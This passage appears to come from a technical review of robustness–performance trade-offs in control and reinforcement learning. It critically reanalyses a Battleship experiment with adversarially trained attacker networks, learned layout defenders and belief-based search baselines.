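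Sometimes the first units are almost free. In linear-quadratic control, a controller keeps a system near a target state. The state responds linearly to the controls, and the cost is the sum of the squared errors and the squared control effort. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, add an adversary that pushes the system on top of the usual random noise. The adversary pays a price of $\gamma^2$ per unit of squared push, so a larger $\gamma$ means a weaker adversary. For large enough $\gamma$, their bounds on the extra nominal cost of the robust controller have the form

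$$c_1\,\frac{\sigma_w^2\,\eta^2}{\gamma^4} \;\le\; \text{extra nominal cost} \;\le\; c_2\,\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\nu\,\gamma^4}.$$

Here $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance of the noise, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the system. $\eta$ measures how strongly disturbances can move the system under the ordinary controller, and $\nu$ measures how well the controls can move it in the direction where they have least influence. The lower bound is positive except in degenerate systems, so robustness reduces nominal performance in this setting. But as the adversary weakens, the loss shrinks roughly sixteenfold each time $\gamma$ doubles.

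A system with a single variable shows both effects. Let each step add the control, the noise and the adversary's push to the error $x$, and let the cost per step be the squared error plus the squared control. The best controller subtracts $kx$ at each step, and the equations of Lee and colleagues reduce to $k^2 + k = \gamma^2/(\gamma^2-1)$. With noise of variance 1, the nominal cost is $(1+k^2)/(1-(1-k)^2)$. The worst-case gain, which is the most cost an adversary can cause per unit of squared push, is $1 + 1/k^2$.

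| Adversary's price $\gamma^2$ | Correction $k$ | Nominal cost | Worst-case gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.618 | 1.618 | 3.62 |
| 20 | 0.641 | 1.620 | 3.43 |
| 10 | 0.667 | 1.625 | 3.25 |
| 4 | 0.758 | 1.673 | 2.74 |
| Approaching 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

At $\gamma^2 = 10$, the worst-case gain is 10% lower than without an adversary, and the nominal cost is only 0.4% higher. Full robustness lowers the gain by 45% and raises the nominal cost by 24%. The nominal cost is flat near its minimum, so the first small changes in $k$ barely raise it. In matching pennies, the payoff is a straight line in $h$ with no flat region, so even the first unit of robustness lowers the nominal payoff by 0.35.

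In simulations of a system with a position and a velocity, Lee and colleagues found that the trade-off between robustness and nominal performance narrowed as the controls gained more influence over the position. On a simplified model of a Boeing 747, their robust controller performed about as well as the ordinary one when the only disturbance was random noise.

### When robustness is free

Robustness costs nothing if the nominal distribution is itself the hardest one, meaning the distribution on which even a policy prepared for it does worst. This follows from a minimax theorem, which Ahuja proves for games with hidden starting conditions:

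$$\min_{\mu} \max_{\rho \in \mathcal{P}} V(\mu, \rho) \;=\; \max_{\rho \in \mathcal{P}} \min_{\mu} V(\mu, \rho).$$

In Battleship, $\mu$ is a random choice among complete firing plans, $\rho$ is a distribution over ship layouts, $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of distributions the adversary may use, and $V$ is the average number of shots. The player commits first on the left-hand side, and the adversary commits first on the right. By the theorem, neither side gains by going second, provided both can randomise.

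The proof represents Battleship as an enormous table. Each row is a plan for where to fire after each possible record of shots and results, and each column is a distribution from a finite list. The adversary can choose any mixture of these distributions. A finite board allows only finitely many records, and therefore finitely many plans, so von Neumann's minimax theorem for finite games applies. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) had already proved the equality for a player facing one of finitely many unknown environments.

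Let $v$ be the common value of the two sides, $\mu^*$ a minimax policy and $\rho^*$ the hardest distribution. The policy $\mu^*$ averages at most $v$ shots on every allowed distribution, including $\rho^*$, and no policy can average fewer than $v$ shots on $\rho^*$. So $\mu^*$ averages exactly $v$ shots on $\rho^*$, which is the best possible result there. If $\rho^*$ is also the nominal distribution, $\mu^*$ is optimal in both the worst case and the nominal case, so robustness doesn't worsen nominal performance.

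The coin-tossing searcher in the five-cell strip game is an example because it averages 3 shots on every layout. Androulakis (2014) calls such a policy "equalising" in *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret* and notes that it is optimal for some belief about the conditions.

The result shows only that at least one nominally optimal policy is robust. On the strip, the plain searcher also averages 3 shots, but it needs 4 when the ship is at cells 4–5. In matching pennies, every policy earns 2/3 against an opponent who plays heads two thirds of the time. Always playing heads is therefore optimal against that opponent, but another opponent can hold it to 0. Kleine Buening and colleagues point out that every fixed distribution has an optimal policy that never randomises, but that such a policy may not solve the worst-case problem. Ordinary training on the hardest distribution can therefore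 stop at an exploitable policy, because a robust optimal policy would have the same nominal loss.

Giving every condition equal probability doesn't necessarily produce the hardest distribution. In matching pennies, an opponent who flips a fair coin is easier than one who plays heads two thirds of the time. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that the hardest distribution varied from problem to problem, and that policies prepared for it were more robust than policies prepared for a uniform one.

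Policies can also have the same worst-case performance but perform differently in less hostile conditions. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, by Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025), breaks such ties by choosing, from the policies with the best worst-case result, one that also does as well as possible in those conditions. This improves ordinary play without weakening the worst-case guarantee.

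Grand-Clément (2026) gives the general rule in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. Every policy with the best worst-case result is on the frontier in a weak sense, meaning that no other policy does strictly better in every condition. At least one of these policies is on it in the full sense, meaning that improving its result in one condition would worsen its result in another. Any that are not could do better in some condition without doing worse in any other, which is a good reason to break ties by nominal performance.

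### What training on a mixture guarantees

Developers often train on a mixture of nominal and shifted games, and Ahuja shows what this achieves when training is perfect. Let $\rho_U$ be the nominal distribution, $\rho_D$ a fixed shifted one and $\lambda$ a share strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose a policy exactly minimises

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\rho_D}[\text{shots}] + (1-\lambda)\, \mathbb{E}_{\rho_U}[\text{shots}].$$

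If a policy minimizes a weighted sum of the shots needed on the two distributions, no other policy needs fewer shots on both, since such a policy would have a lower sum. Ahuja states the result in this weak form. Because both weights are positive, the same argument also rules out a policy that ties on one distribution and does better on the other.

The guarantee covers only those two distributions. Suppose a developer in the matching pennies game adds a fixed opponent who always plays tails. The best reply to the mixture is to play heads every time if the added opponent supplies less than about 26% of the games, and tails every time above that share. Always playing tails earns 2 against the added opponent, so no policy does better against both opponents in the mixture. But it earns only 0.2 against the usual opponent, and 0 against one who switches to always playing heads. The minimax policy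 earns 2/3 against either of these.

An adversary that adapts to the policy avoids this outcome. The dividing point between always heads and the minimax policy is then the same share, about 26%. Changing the share still cannot reliably produce the policies in between, because they are optimal only at exactly that share, where they all tie. A developer who wants a nominal payoff of 0.76 and a guarantee of 0.40 has to maximise nominal payoff with the guarantee as a constraint.

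The result also requires exactly minimising the average number of shots. Ahuja trained the Battleship networks on a discounted objective, in which each shot is penalised 1% less than the one before. Under that objective, a policy that needs 50 shots in half its games and 100 in the rest scores better than one that always needs 73, even though its average is higher, at 75. The discount under-penalises very long games, which are the ones robust training is supposed to shorten. The plans in the theorem can also respond to which ships have sunk, but the networks' input did not include that information.

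### Policies inside the frontier

A policy inside the frontier can improve on both measures at once. In matching pennies against the usual opponent, switching from a fair coin to playing heads two thirds of the time raises the nominal payoff from 0.55 to 0.67 and the guarantee from 0.50 to 0.67. Both rise because the fair coin was a poor policy, so the comparison doesn't show that robustness helps ordinary play. Beyond two thirds heads, any further gain in nominal payoff would reduce the guarantee.

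The same caution applies to Battleship. Ahuja's networks were far inside the frontier, since the belief-based programs did much better in both conditions. A difference in nominal performance between two such networks partly reflects where training happened to stop, and this effect is hard to separate from any loss due to robustness.

More training on ordinary games may not bring a policy to the frontier. In *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction*, Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) construct a game in which the worst-case environment leads to states that the nominal one never reaches. Any method that learns only by playing in the nominal environment falls short of robust play, and the average shortfall doesn't shrink with more games. In that case, the developer needs a simulator or other data that covers the missing states.

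### Can optimal and robust policies coincide?

Researchers have disputed whether robustness to false observations must reduce ordinary performance. Earlier theory found that a policy with the best worst-case result from every state may not exist, which suggested a conflict between robustness and optimal play. Later work restricted the adversary to false observations that leave the best action unchanged. A policy that acts optimally in every state is then optimal both with and without attacks, because the best action in the false state is also the best in the true state.

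In *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2026) accept this result but find that training does not achieve it in practice. They compared ordinary training with worst-case training on four simulated robots. Worst-case training made the robots much harder to disrupt but cut their returns by 32% to 72% when there was no attack.

One explanation for the loss in nominal performance is the way these networks learn. Policy-gradient training makes small changes that improve the objective and stops when no small change helps, even if the policy is still far from the best one. A very strong adversary sharply lowers the score of every fragile policy, so training cannot move from one robust policy to a better one if the route passes through fragile policies. In a small problem with two states and two actions, training got stuck at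 a poor solution from about a third of the starting policies.

Li and colleagues therefore replaced the strongest adversary with one that changes the policy's choice of action as much as possible, whether or not the change does much harm. This alone raised returns without an attack by 75% to 156%, and the lowest return under six kinds of attack by 4% to 209%. They also tried adding the ordinary training objective to each version. Each table cell gives the return without an attack, then the lowest return under the six attacks.

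| Robot | Ordinary training | Strongest adversary | Strongest adversary plus ordinary objective | Milder adversary plus ordinary objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,699 / 1,130 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,206 / 2,496 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,997 / 1,086 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,390 / 1,185 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

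For all four robots, training with the milder adversary and the ordinary objective gave higher returns, both without an attack and under the most damaging attack, than training with the strongest adversary alone. As far as these attacks can show, the policies trained against the strongest adversary alone could have had better nominal performance without being less robust, and most of their nominal loss came from poor training. On HalfCheetah, adding the ordinary objective raised the return without an attack from 1,412 to 4,997 and left the lowest return under attack almost unchanged.

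It is less clear whether robust training still slightly lowers returns when there is no attack. With the milder adversary and the ordinary objective, returns without an attack were 4% lower than with ordinary training on HalfCheetah and 7% lower on Ant, but both differences are smaller than the standard deviation of the ordinary policy's returns. The theory may not fully apply to these robots. The proof that one policy is best both with and without attacks excludes false observations that could change the best action. The best forces on a robot's joints usually change gradually with its posture, so false observations of the size used in the tests could change the best action.

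## What did robust training buy in the Battleship experiment?

Poor training explained most of the performance that the simulated robots seemed to lose by becoming robust. The networks in the Battleship experiment also played far below the best available standard, so the fall in their robustness gap is hard to interpret. Training on shifted ship layouts improved their play on SPREAD, the shifted distribution used for testing, but most of that improvement was from worse than random to roughly random. Simple programs that track where the ships might be still needed about 45 fewer shots.

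### How the experiment worked

In Ahuja's terminology, the attacker fires and the defender hides the ships. The adversary here is therefore the defender, whose only move is to choose the distribution of ship layouts.

Five scripted generators place the ships. UNIFORM is the nominal distribution and SPREAD is the stress distribution. The other three, EDGE, CLUSTER and PARITY, appear to be named for the patterns they favour. Ahuja compared their geometry and found that SPREAD moved the centre of the fleet furthest from its position under UNIFORM. SPREAD also had the lowest clustering score, at 15.97 against 18.05 for UNIFORM. On these grounds Ahuja calls it the strongest geometric shift of the five, although CLUSTER changed the clustering score by more, to 21.55. A low loss on SPREAD is weak evidence about the worst case, because a larger geometric shift is not necessarily a harder one and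 the trained networks' results don't cover the other three scripted shifts.

The paper does not state the size of the board or the fleet. *Constrained Optimal Querying* (2022) describes a 10 by 10 board as typical, and Ahuja's figures fit such a board with the standard fleet of five ships covering 17 cells. A player who fires at random at $N$ cells, $k$ of which hold ships, needs $k(N+1)/(k+1)$ shots on average to sink the fleet. With 17 ship cells out of 100, the average is 95.4 shots, with a standard deviation of 4.8. Ahuja's random player averaged 96.0 shots on UNIFORM and 95.5 on SPREAD, with standard deviations of 4.2 and 4.8, so a board of 100 cells is a safe working assumption. Scores from different Battleship studies are not directly comparable, because fleets vary. The Battleship task in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*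 (2024), for example, has four ships covering 14 cells, for which random fire would average 94.3 shots with a standard deviation of 5.8.

The attacker is a neural network that receives three grids, marking hits, misses and untried cells, and gives each cell a probability of being the next target. A mask sets the probability to zero for any cell the attacker has already fired at, so no game on this board can last more than 100 shots. The attacker loses one point for every shot before the last.

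Ahuja trained the network with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. In each round, the network plays a batch of games, and PPO estimates which shots turned out better than expected and makes them more likely. PPO also removes the incentive to change any shot's probability by more than about 20% in one round, because a large change based on a few lucky games can ruin a policy.

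The first stage of the experiment compared three training regimes:

- Regime A always used UNIFORM.
- Regime B used a fixed mixture of UNIFORM and shifted generators.
- Regime C alternated between blocks of nominal games and blocks dominated by stress games.

Ahuja ran each training regime three times, with a different random seed and 2 million shots per run. At about 90 shots per game, each run covered some 22,000 games, which PPO used in 61 rounds.

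Three scripted players serve as baselines. One fires at random, ProbMap fires at the cell most likely to hold a ship, and Particle Belief keeps a sample of layouts that fit the results so far.

### What the smaller gap consists of

The table gives the average number of shots needed to sink the fleet, so lower is better. For the networks, the ± figures are standard deviations across the three runs. The last two columns compare each player with random fire on the same distribution, and a negative number means random fire did better.

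| Player | UNIFORM | SPREAD | Gap | Shots saved over random, UNIFORM | Shots saved over random, SPREAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regime A (UNIFORM only) | 90.00 ± 1.72 | 100.33 ± 1.18 | 10.33 | 6.0 | −4.8 |
| Regime B (fixed mixture) | 91.33 ± 0.62 | 94.47 ± 0.62 | 3.13 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Regime C (alternating) | 93.33 ± 2.04 | 84.44 ± 1.62 | −8.89 | 2.7 | 11.1 |
| Random | 96.0 | 95.5 | −0.5 | – | – |
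| ProbMap | 44.7 | 49.5 | 4.8 | 51.3 | 46.0 |
| Particle Belief | 48.2 | 51.1 | 2.9 | 47.8 | 44.4 |

Ahuja reads the drop in the gap from A to B as the strongest support for the paper's main claim, that exposure to shifted layouts makes a policy more robust. The paper does not split the drop into its parts, but they can be calculated from the averages. B's gap is 7.2 shots smaller than A's, with 5.9 of those shots coming from better play on SPREAD and 1.3 from worse play on UNIFORM. The worse play on UNIFORM narrows the gap but is of no use.

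The 1.3-shot loss on UNIFORM may not be real. Each regime had only three runs, and regime A's nominal scores vary enough between runs that the difference is uncertain by about three or four shots either way. Even if the loss is real, it may come from less practice rather than from robustness itself, because all the regimes had the same number of training shots and B spent fewer of them on UNIFORM than A did. The 5.9-shot improvement on SPREAD is several times larger than the variation between runs would explain.

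Most of that improvement only brought B level with random fire. On SPREAD, regime A did 4.8 shots worse than random and B did one shot better, a lead small enough to be due to chance. B's training seems to have removed a harmful habit without adding much useful play.

Regime C learned more about SPREAD, where it beat random fire by 11 shots, but on UNIFORM it needed 3.3 more shots than A. Ahuja attributes this to a trade-off in which more emphasis on the adversary improves play under stress and worsens ordinary play. The nominal averages do rise from A to B to C, but with only three runs, the difference between A and C could also be due to chance. C's negative gap means only that UNIFORM had become harder for it than SPREAD. C and B performed almost equally on their respective worse distributions, needing 93.3 and 94.5 shots.

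The gap is a poor measure of strength, as the scripted players show. ProbMap's gap of 4.8 is larger than B's 3.1, so B is the more robust of the two by that measure, but ProbMap needed 47 fewer shots than B on UNIFORM and 45 fewer on SPREAD. Random fire has the gap closest to zero, as it did on the five-cell strip, and even its half-shot gap is sampling noise.

Ahuja acknowledges that the networks are weak and presents the results as relative gains in robustness, not as good Battleship play. The paper also suggests that part of the gap between the networks and the scripted players may come from the network's input and design, not only from too little training. The gap matters for the robustness claim too, because the scripted players lead on both the nominal and the shifted distributions. The networks' weaker ordinary play therefore did not come with an advantage over the scripted players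 under shift. Someone who expected only SPREAD layouts would still do far better with ProbMap than with even the network trained under regime C.

### An impossible average and a crowded tail

Regime A's reported average of 100.33 shots on SPREAD cannot be correct. The paper gives the regime's conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean of the worst tenth of games, as 100.00, and the mean of all games cannot be higher than the mean of the worst tenth. Masking also limits a game on 100 cells to 100 shots, yet the reported spread between runs implies that at least one of the three runs averaged about 101. A larger board would resolve only the second contradiction.

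How much this mistake matters depends on its cause. If the program counted an extra shot in every game under every regime, the differences between regimes would be unchanged. If the mistake affects only this entry, regime A's true average was at most 100 shots, and B's gain on SPREAD was at most 5.5 shots, possibly much less.

Even an average just under 100 would be strange. A game lasts 100 shots only if the last cell the attacker tries holds a ship, which happens in 17% of games under random fire. Regime A would have had to leave a ship cell until the end, or nearly the end, in almost every game. A network can learn a rigid firing order that suits UNIFORM, and SPREAD may happen to favour the cells that come last in that order. But the headline gap depends on this one score, which should be measured again before anyone relies on it.

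Ahuja also reports that exposure to stress made the worst games shorter, but the evidence is thin because so many games end at or near the 100-shot limit. CVaR on SPREAD was 100.00 for regime A, 99.33 ± 1.15 for B and 98.89 ± 1.92 for C. Since no run can exceed 100, these means and deviations show that B's runs must have been 100, 100 and 98, and C's 100, 100 and about 96.7. Two of the three runs in both B and C therefore showed no improvement. The 95th percentile was 100 in all three of B's runs and two of C's, and 97 in C's other run.

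Another doubt is that regime C's 84.4 shots on SPREAD look like the result of practice on the test condition. Its stress blocks draw on the stress distribution, which is SPREAD in the paper's notation. Ahuja's claim that exposure to shifted layouts reduced the gap on "held-out stress distributions" therefore does not fit regime C, because "held-out" would mean that the networks had not trained on the distribution used to test them.

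The paper describes regime B's training only as a fixed mixture of nominal and shifted defenders, which may or may not have included SPREAD. If it did, B's result shows that a network does better on layouts it has trained on, though by surprisingly little. If the shifted defenders were only EDGE, CLUSTER and PARITY, the result is more interesting, because B learned to avoid a failure it had not encountered in training. B's score is close to random, which is compatible with either possibility.

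### Training a defender

A scripted generator does not adapt to how the attacker plays, so in the second stage Ahuja replaced it with a defender that learns. This stage used the alternating training loop described earlier, starting from a first-stage attacker. In generation $k$, the defender produced layouts with distribution $\rho_k$. The attacker then trained on layouts drawn from $\rho_k$ with probability $\lambda$ and from UNIFORM otherwise, and Ahuja tested the old and new attackers on UNIFORM, SPREAD and $\rho_k$.

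Ahuja ran three generations from each of three seeds. The attacker had 1 million steps of training per generation and the defender 50,000.

Three diagnostics track whether each side is doing its job. Let $\pi_{k-1}$ be the attacker before retraining, $\pi_k$ the attacker afterwards, and $S(\pi, \rho)$ the average number of shots that policy $\pi$ needs on distribution $\rho$. With $\rho_U$ for UNIFORM, the diagnostics are

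$$d_k = S(\pi_{k-1}, \rho_k) - S(\pi_{k-1}, \rho_U),$$

$$a_k = S(\pi_k, \rho_k) - S(\pi_{k-1}, \rho_k), \qquad u_k = S(\pi_k, \rho_U) - S(\pi_{k-1}, \rho_U).$$

The defender diagnostic $d_k$ is positive if the learned layouts are harder than UNIFORM for the old attacker. The other two diagnostics measure how retraining changed the attacker's score on the learned layouts and on UNIFORM, so a negative number means the retrained attacker took fewer shots.

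Besides the minimax theorem, Ahuja proves two inequalities that connect these numbers to the quality of training. Suppose the defender's layouts are within $\varepsilon_D$ shots of the hardest distribution it could have chosen, and the new attacker is within $\varepsilon_A$ shots of the best possible score on its training mixture. Then

$$d_k \ge -\varepsilon_D, \qquad \lambda a_k + (1-\lambda) u_k \le \varepsilon_A.$$

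Both inequalities hold because each side could have done nothing. The defender could have chosen UNIFORM, which would have made $d_k$ zero, and the attacker could have kept its old policy, which would have made $a_k$ and $u_k$ zero. The second inequality also explains why Ahuja warns against judging $a_k$ alone. An attacker may get slightly worse on UNIFORM and still have trained well if it gained enough on the learned layouts.

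The inequalities can show that training went badly, but not that it went well. If $d_k$ is −2, the defender fell at least two shots short of its best option. If $d_k$ is +3, the defender found a distribution harder than UNIFORM, but there might still be one that makes the attacker take ten more shots.

Sometimes the developer doesn't need to train a defender. Mixing generators gives a defender no advantage against a fixed attacker, so if the defender is limited to a few generators, the developer could test each one and keep the one that is hardest for the attacker.

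### What the learned defender found

The table groups the results by generation. The three diagnostics come first, followed by the new attacker's average shots on each distribution.

| Generation | Seed | Defender diagnostic $d_k$ | Change on learned layouts $a_k$ | Change on UNIFORM $u_k$ | Shots on SPREAD | Shots on learned layouts | Shots on UNIFORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | −2.15 | +1.37 | −0.96 | 91.8 | 90.5 | 90.3 |
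| 1 | 123 | +1.47 | −1.49 | −0.31 | 92.3 | 89.1 | 88.8 |
| 1 | 777 | −1.93 | +0.50 | −1.04 | 88.5 | 89.3 | 89.7 |
| 2 | 42 | −0.14 | +0.45 | +0.06 | 90.9 | 90.0 | 89.8 |
| 2 | 123 | +1.93 | −1.17 | +0.35 | 87.1 | 89.6 | 89.2 |
| 2 | 777 | +0.18 | −0.05 | −0.13 | 86.3 | 89.5 | 89.3 |
| 3 | 42 | +0.26 | −0.73 | +0.18 | 89.1 | 88.5 | 89.1 |
| 3 | 123 | −1.35 | +0.23 | +0.53 | 82.8 | 87.5 | 89.2 |
| 3 | 777 | +3.19 | −3.38 | −0.88 | 83.2 | 88.6 | 87.9 |

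The signs of $a_k$ here are reversed from Ahuja's table because the printed signs contradict the other columns and would make the attacker's largest improvement look like its largest deterioration. In the last row, the learned layouts took 3.19 more shots than UNIFORM before retraining and only 0.7 more afterwards, while the UNIFORM score fell by 0.88. The score on the learned layouts must therefore have fallen by about 3.4 shots, but the printed value is +3.38, a deterioration by the paper's own definition. The same calculation contradicts the printed sign in all nine rows.

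With the signs corrected, attackers improved on the learned layouts in five of the nine generations. In two of the other four, generation 2 of seed 42 and generation 3 of seed 123, retraining made the attacker slightly worse on both parts of its mixture.

The defenders achieved very little. Their layouts were harder than UNIFORM in five generations and easier in four, and on average they made the attacker take 0.16 extra shots. An untrained defender that copied UNIFORM would have added no shots. SPREAD, which no program had to learn, made regime A take about ten extra shots.

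Ahuja concludes that the diagnostics were negative because the defenders were undertrained for lack of computing budget, not because the formulation of the game was flawed. This is reasonable, since the attacker had twenty times as many steps. The evidence is a test with a larger defender budget, in which the defender diagnostic for the first generation of seed 42 rose from −1.42 at 50,000 steps to +0.10 at 200,000.

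This is a single comparison, and the result at the larger budget is barely above zero. It also doesn't account for how much the diagnostic varies at a fixed budget. The paper reports the 50,000-step condition twice for seeds 42 and 123. In the second generation of seed 42, the diagnostic is −0.14 in one table and −2.02 in the other. In the third generation of seed 123, it is −1.35 in one and +0.19 in the other. These differences of 1.5 to 1.9 shots are as large as the 1.5-shot effect that Ahuja attributes to quadrupling the budget. More training may well produce a stronger defender, but this test does not show that it does.

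### Are the diagnostics larger than the noise?

Ahuja supplies a theorem for deciding when the sign of a diagnostic is trustworthy. If the tester plays $n_D$ games on the learned layouts and $n_U$ on UNIFORM, and no game can last longer than $T$ shots, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the measured defender diagnostic differs from the true one by no more than

$$T\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n_D}} + T\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n_U}}.$$

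With $T = 100$, 95% confidence, and 50 games on one distribution and 100 on the other, the bound's two terms are 20.9 and 14.8, which add up to about 36 shots. The largest diagnostic in the table is 3.4. To use this bound to certify whether a three-shot difference is positive or negative, a tester would need nearly 10,000 games on each distribution.

The bound is very conservative because it allows for games that vary as much as the 100-shot limit permits. The scripted players' games had standard deviations of roughly 4 to 9 shots. If the networks' games vary by a similar amount, an ordinary 95% margin for 50 and 100 games is closer to two or three shots. With that margin, the defender diagnostic of +3.19 for seed 777 may be a real effect, and most of the others are indistinguishable from zero.

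The table also indicates how large the noise is. Each attacker from the first two generations has two UNIFORM scores, one from the end of its own training and one from the next generation, where it serves as the old attacker. The later score is the new attacker's score minus $u_k$. The second-generation attacker of seed 42, for example, scored 89.8 the first time and 88.9 the second. Across the six such pairs, the two scores differ by between 0.05 and 0.9 shots, although the networks should be identical. Diagnostics of a few tenths of a shot therefore can't be distinguished from noise.

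Noise can also make the game appear to work well. In all nine generations, the attacker improved on the learned layouts if the defender diagnostic was positive and got worse if it was negative. Some of this pattern would appear even if neither side had learned anything, because both diagnostics depend on the old attacker's score on the learned layouts. If that score is too high by chance, the defender looks harder than it is, and the new attacker seems to have improved more than it did. The pattern therefore doesn't by itself show that attackers learn when they face a hard defender. A tester could avoid this problem by measuring the old attacker twice, on separate sets of games, and using one result for each diagnostic.

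### Why did the later attackers do better?

The learned defenders were weak, but the attackers trained against them had the best all-round scores of any networks in the experiment. In eight of the nine generations, the attacker beat regime A's average on both UNIFORM and SPREAD. By the third generation, the three attackers needed an average of 88.7 shots on UNIFORM, compared with 90.0 for regime A and 93.3 for regime C. On SPREAD they needed 85.0, close to regime C's 84.4 and far fewer than regime A's 100.3.

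This weakens the case that the first stage showed a trade-off, because the networks' own scores confirm that regimes A and C were inside the performance frontier.

The extra training is an obvious explanation for the gains. A third-generation attacker had trained for 5 million steps, including 2 million in the first stage, which is two and a half times as many as regime A. But between the first and third generations, the average fell by 5.8 shots on SPREAD and only 0.9 on UNIFORM, even though UNIFORM was part of the training mixture throughout. The learned layouts may have had something in common with SPREAD, or the attackers may have become less rigid in a way that happened to help there. Part of the skill could also have come from a first-stage network that had already trained on SPREAD.

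A control run could separate these explanations by training the same starting networks for another 3 million steps on UNIFORM alone, with no defender. If the score on SPREAD improved as much, longer training would explain the gain. If it improved much less, that would suggest the learned defenders helped despite their poor diagnostics, perhaps because variety in the layouts matters more than difficulty. Either way, the third-generation attackers would remain about 44 shots behind ProbMap on UNIFORM and about 36 behind on SPREAD.

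## Why do belief-based searchers play better on the nominal distribution?

ProbMap sinks the fleet on UNIFORM in half as many shots as Ahuja's networks because before each shot it works out where the ships could still be. A network can in principle learn to do the same, but these networks probably lag mainly because their training stopped long before they had. In games with better-trained networks, search adds much less, and in one of them search loses.

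### How a searcher picks a shot

The searcher starts with a prior, which gives every legal layout a probability before the first shot. After each shot it applies Bayes' rule. This multiplies the probability of each layout $B$ by the chance of seeing that result if $B$ were the true layout, then rescales the products to sum to 1:

$$b_{t+1}(B) = \frac{b_t(B)\,\Pr(\text{result} \mid B)}{\sum_{B'} b_t(B')\,\Pr(\text{result} \mid B')}.$$

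In ordinary Battleship that chance is always 0 or 1, so the rule removes the layouts that contradict the result and scales up the probabilities of the rest. On the five-cell strip, a miss at cell 2 removes layouts 1–2 and 2–3, and the probability of each of the other two rises from 1/4 to 1/2.

When information may be wrong, evidence against a layout makes it less likely but doesn't rule it out. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) studies a version of Battleship in which the player can also ask yes-or-no questions of a partner who sees the board. The paper's program assumes that one answer in ten is wrong. If the partner says that the ship on the strip is at 1–2 or 2–3, the probability of each of those layouts rises from 0.25 to 0.45, and that of each of the other two falls to 0.05.

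A full board has too many possible layouts to list at every turn, so searchers approximate the belief state. Placing five ships independently on 100 cells gives 77 billion combinations, and tens of billions remain after removing those in which ships overlap.

One approximation is a map of possible placements, usually built one ship at a time. A five-cell ship has 120 possible placements on an empty 10 by 10 board. Ten of them cover a given central cell, and only two cover a corner. Adding the fraction of placements that cover a cell for all five ships gives a hit probability of about 24% in the centre and 7% in a corner, compared with 17% for a random shot. After a miss, the program deletes the placements that cover that cell. After a shot hits the five-cell ship on a central cell, ten placements remain for it, and each neighbouring cell belongs to four of them. The map is quick to compute,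 but counting ships separately ignores how they block one another.

The other approximation keeps a sample of complete layouts, known as particles, and discards those that contradict each result. It estimates the hit probability at a cell as the share of surviving layouts with a ship there. The sample shrinks quickly. If a program starts with 10,000 layouts and sees five results in turn, each with an estimated probability of 40% just before it occurs, about 100 layouts remain. With 100 layouts, an estimated hit probability of 30% has a standard error of nearly five percentage points, which is enough to make the program rank the wrong cell first. The program therefore has to keep generating new layouts that fit the results so far.

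With either approximation, the simplest way to choose a shot is to fire at the untried cell $u$ with the highest probability of a hit:

$$p_t(u) = \sum_{B \,:\, u \in B} b_t(B).$$

Grand and colleagues use this rule and point out that it accounts only for the next shot. It leaves out how much a miss would reveal, so it doesn't necessarily minimise the length of the game. Planning over all future beliefs is usually impractical because the number of possible records grows too fast.

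ProbMap follows this rule using a placement map, and after a hit it concentrates on neighbouring cells. Particle Belief uses sampled layouts. Ahuja describes it as nearly optimal, but it needed 3.5 more shots than ProbMap on UNIFORM. Sampling error or ProbMap's special treatment of hits could explain the difference.

### What could explain a 45-shot lead?

Missing information probably explains little of the gap. The network's three grids contain everything the belief state depends on except which ships have sunk, because the order of the shots doesn't affect which layouts are possible. Ahuja describes ProbMap as working from the record of hits and misses too. If its code matches that description, it has no more information about the current game than the network does. Even if ProbMap does use sinkings, they probably help only modestly. A player who doesn't know that a ship has sunk may waste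 a shot at each end of it, or roughly ten shots a game for five ships.

Belief-based searchers benefit more from built-in rules than from knowing how often each layout occurs. ProbMap starts with the list of ships and the fact that each is a straight, unbroken line, while the network has to learn both from the length of its games. ProbMap counts all placements equally, which suits UNIFORM better than SPREAD, but its lead over random fire was only about five shots smaller on SPREAD.

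ProbMap also makes a fresh calculation for every position, while a trained network applies the same weights to every board. Even with fixed weights, a small convolutional network, which applies the same calculation at every point on the board, can compute a basic placement map in one pass. In its first layer, a unit for each placement outputs 1 minus the number of misses on that placement's cells, or 0 if the result is negative. The output is therefore 1 if the placement is still possible and 0 otherwise. The second layer counts the possible placements that cover each cell. Training still has to find suitable weights, which is harder in a network with fully connected layers because it has to learn the same pattern separately at every location.

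The discount used in training is a weak explanation. At 0.99 per shot, the penalty for the 90th shot counts only 0.41 as much as the penalty for the first, but the objective still strongly favours play like ProbMap's, because a 90-shot game has a total penalty of about 60, against 36 for a 45-shot game. ProbMap's average discounted penalty on UNIFORM is at most 36.2. On a board of 100 cells with 17 ship cells, any policy with a penalty that low averages at most about 53 shots. So if the network can represent play as good as ProbMap's, perfect training on the discounted objective would produce a policy that averages at most about 8 more shots than ProbMap.

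A more serious obstacle is that the reward gives an untrained network little reason to aim for hits. A hit costs the same one point as a miss and pays off only if the game ends sooner. Suppose $N$ cells are untried, $k$ of them hold ships, and all later shots are random. A hit on the next shot then makes the game shorter than a miss would by an average of

$$\frac{N}{k(k+1)} \text{ shots}.$$

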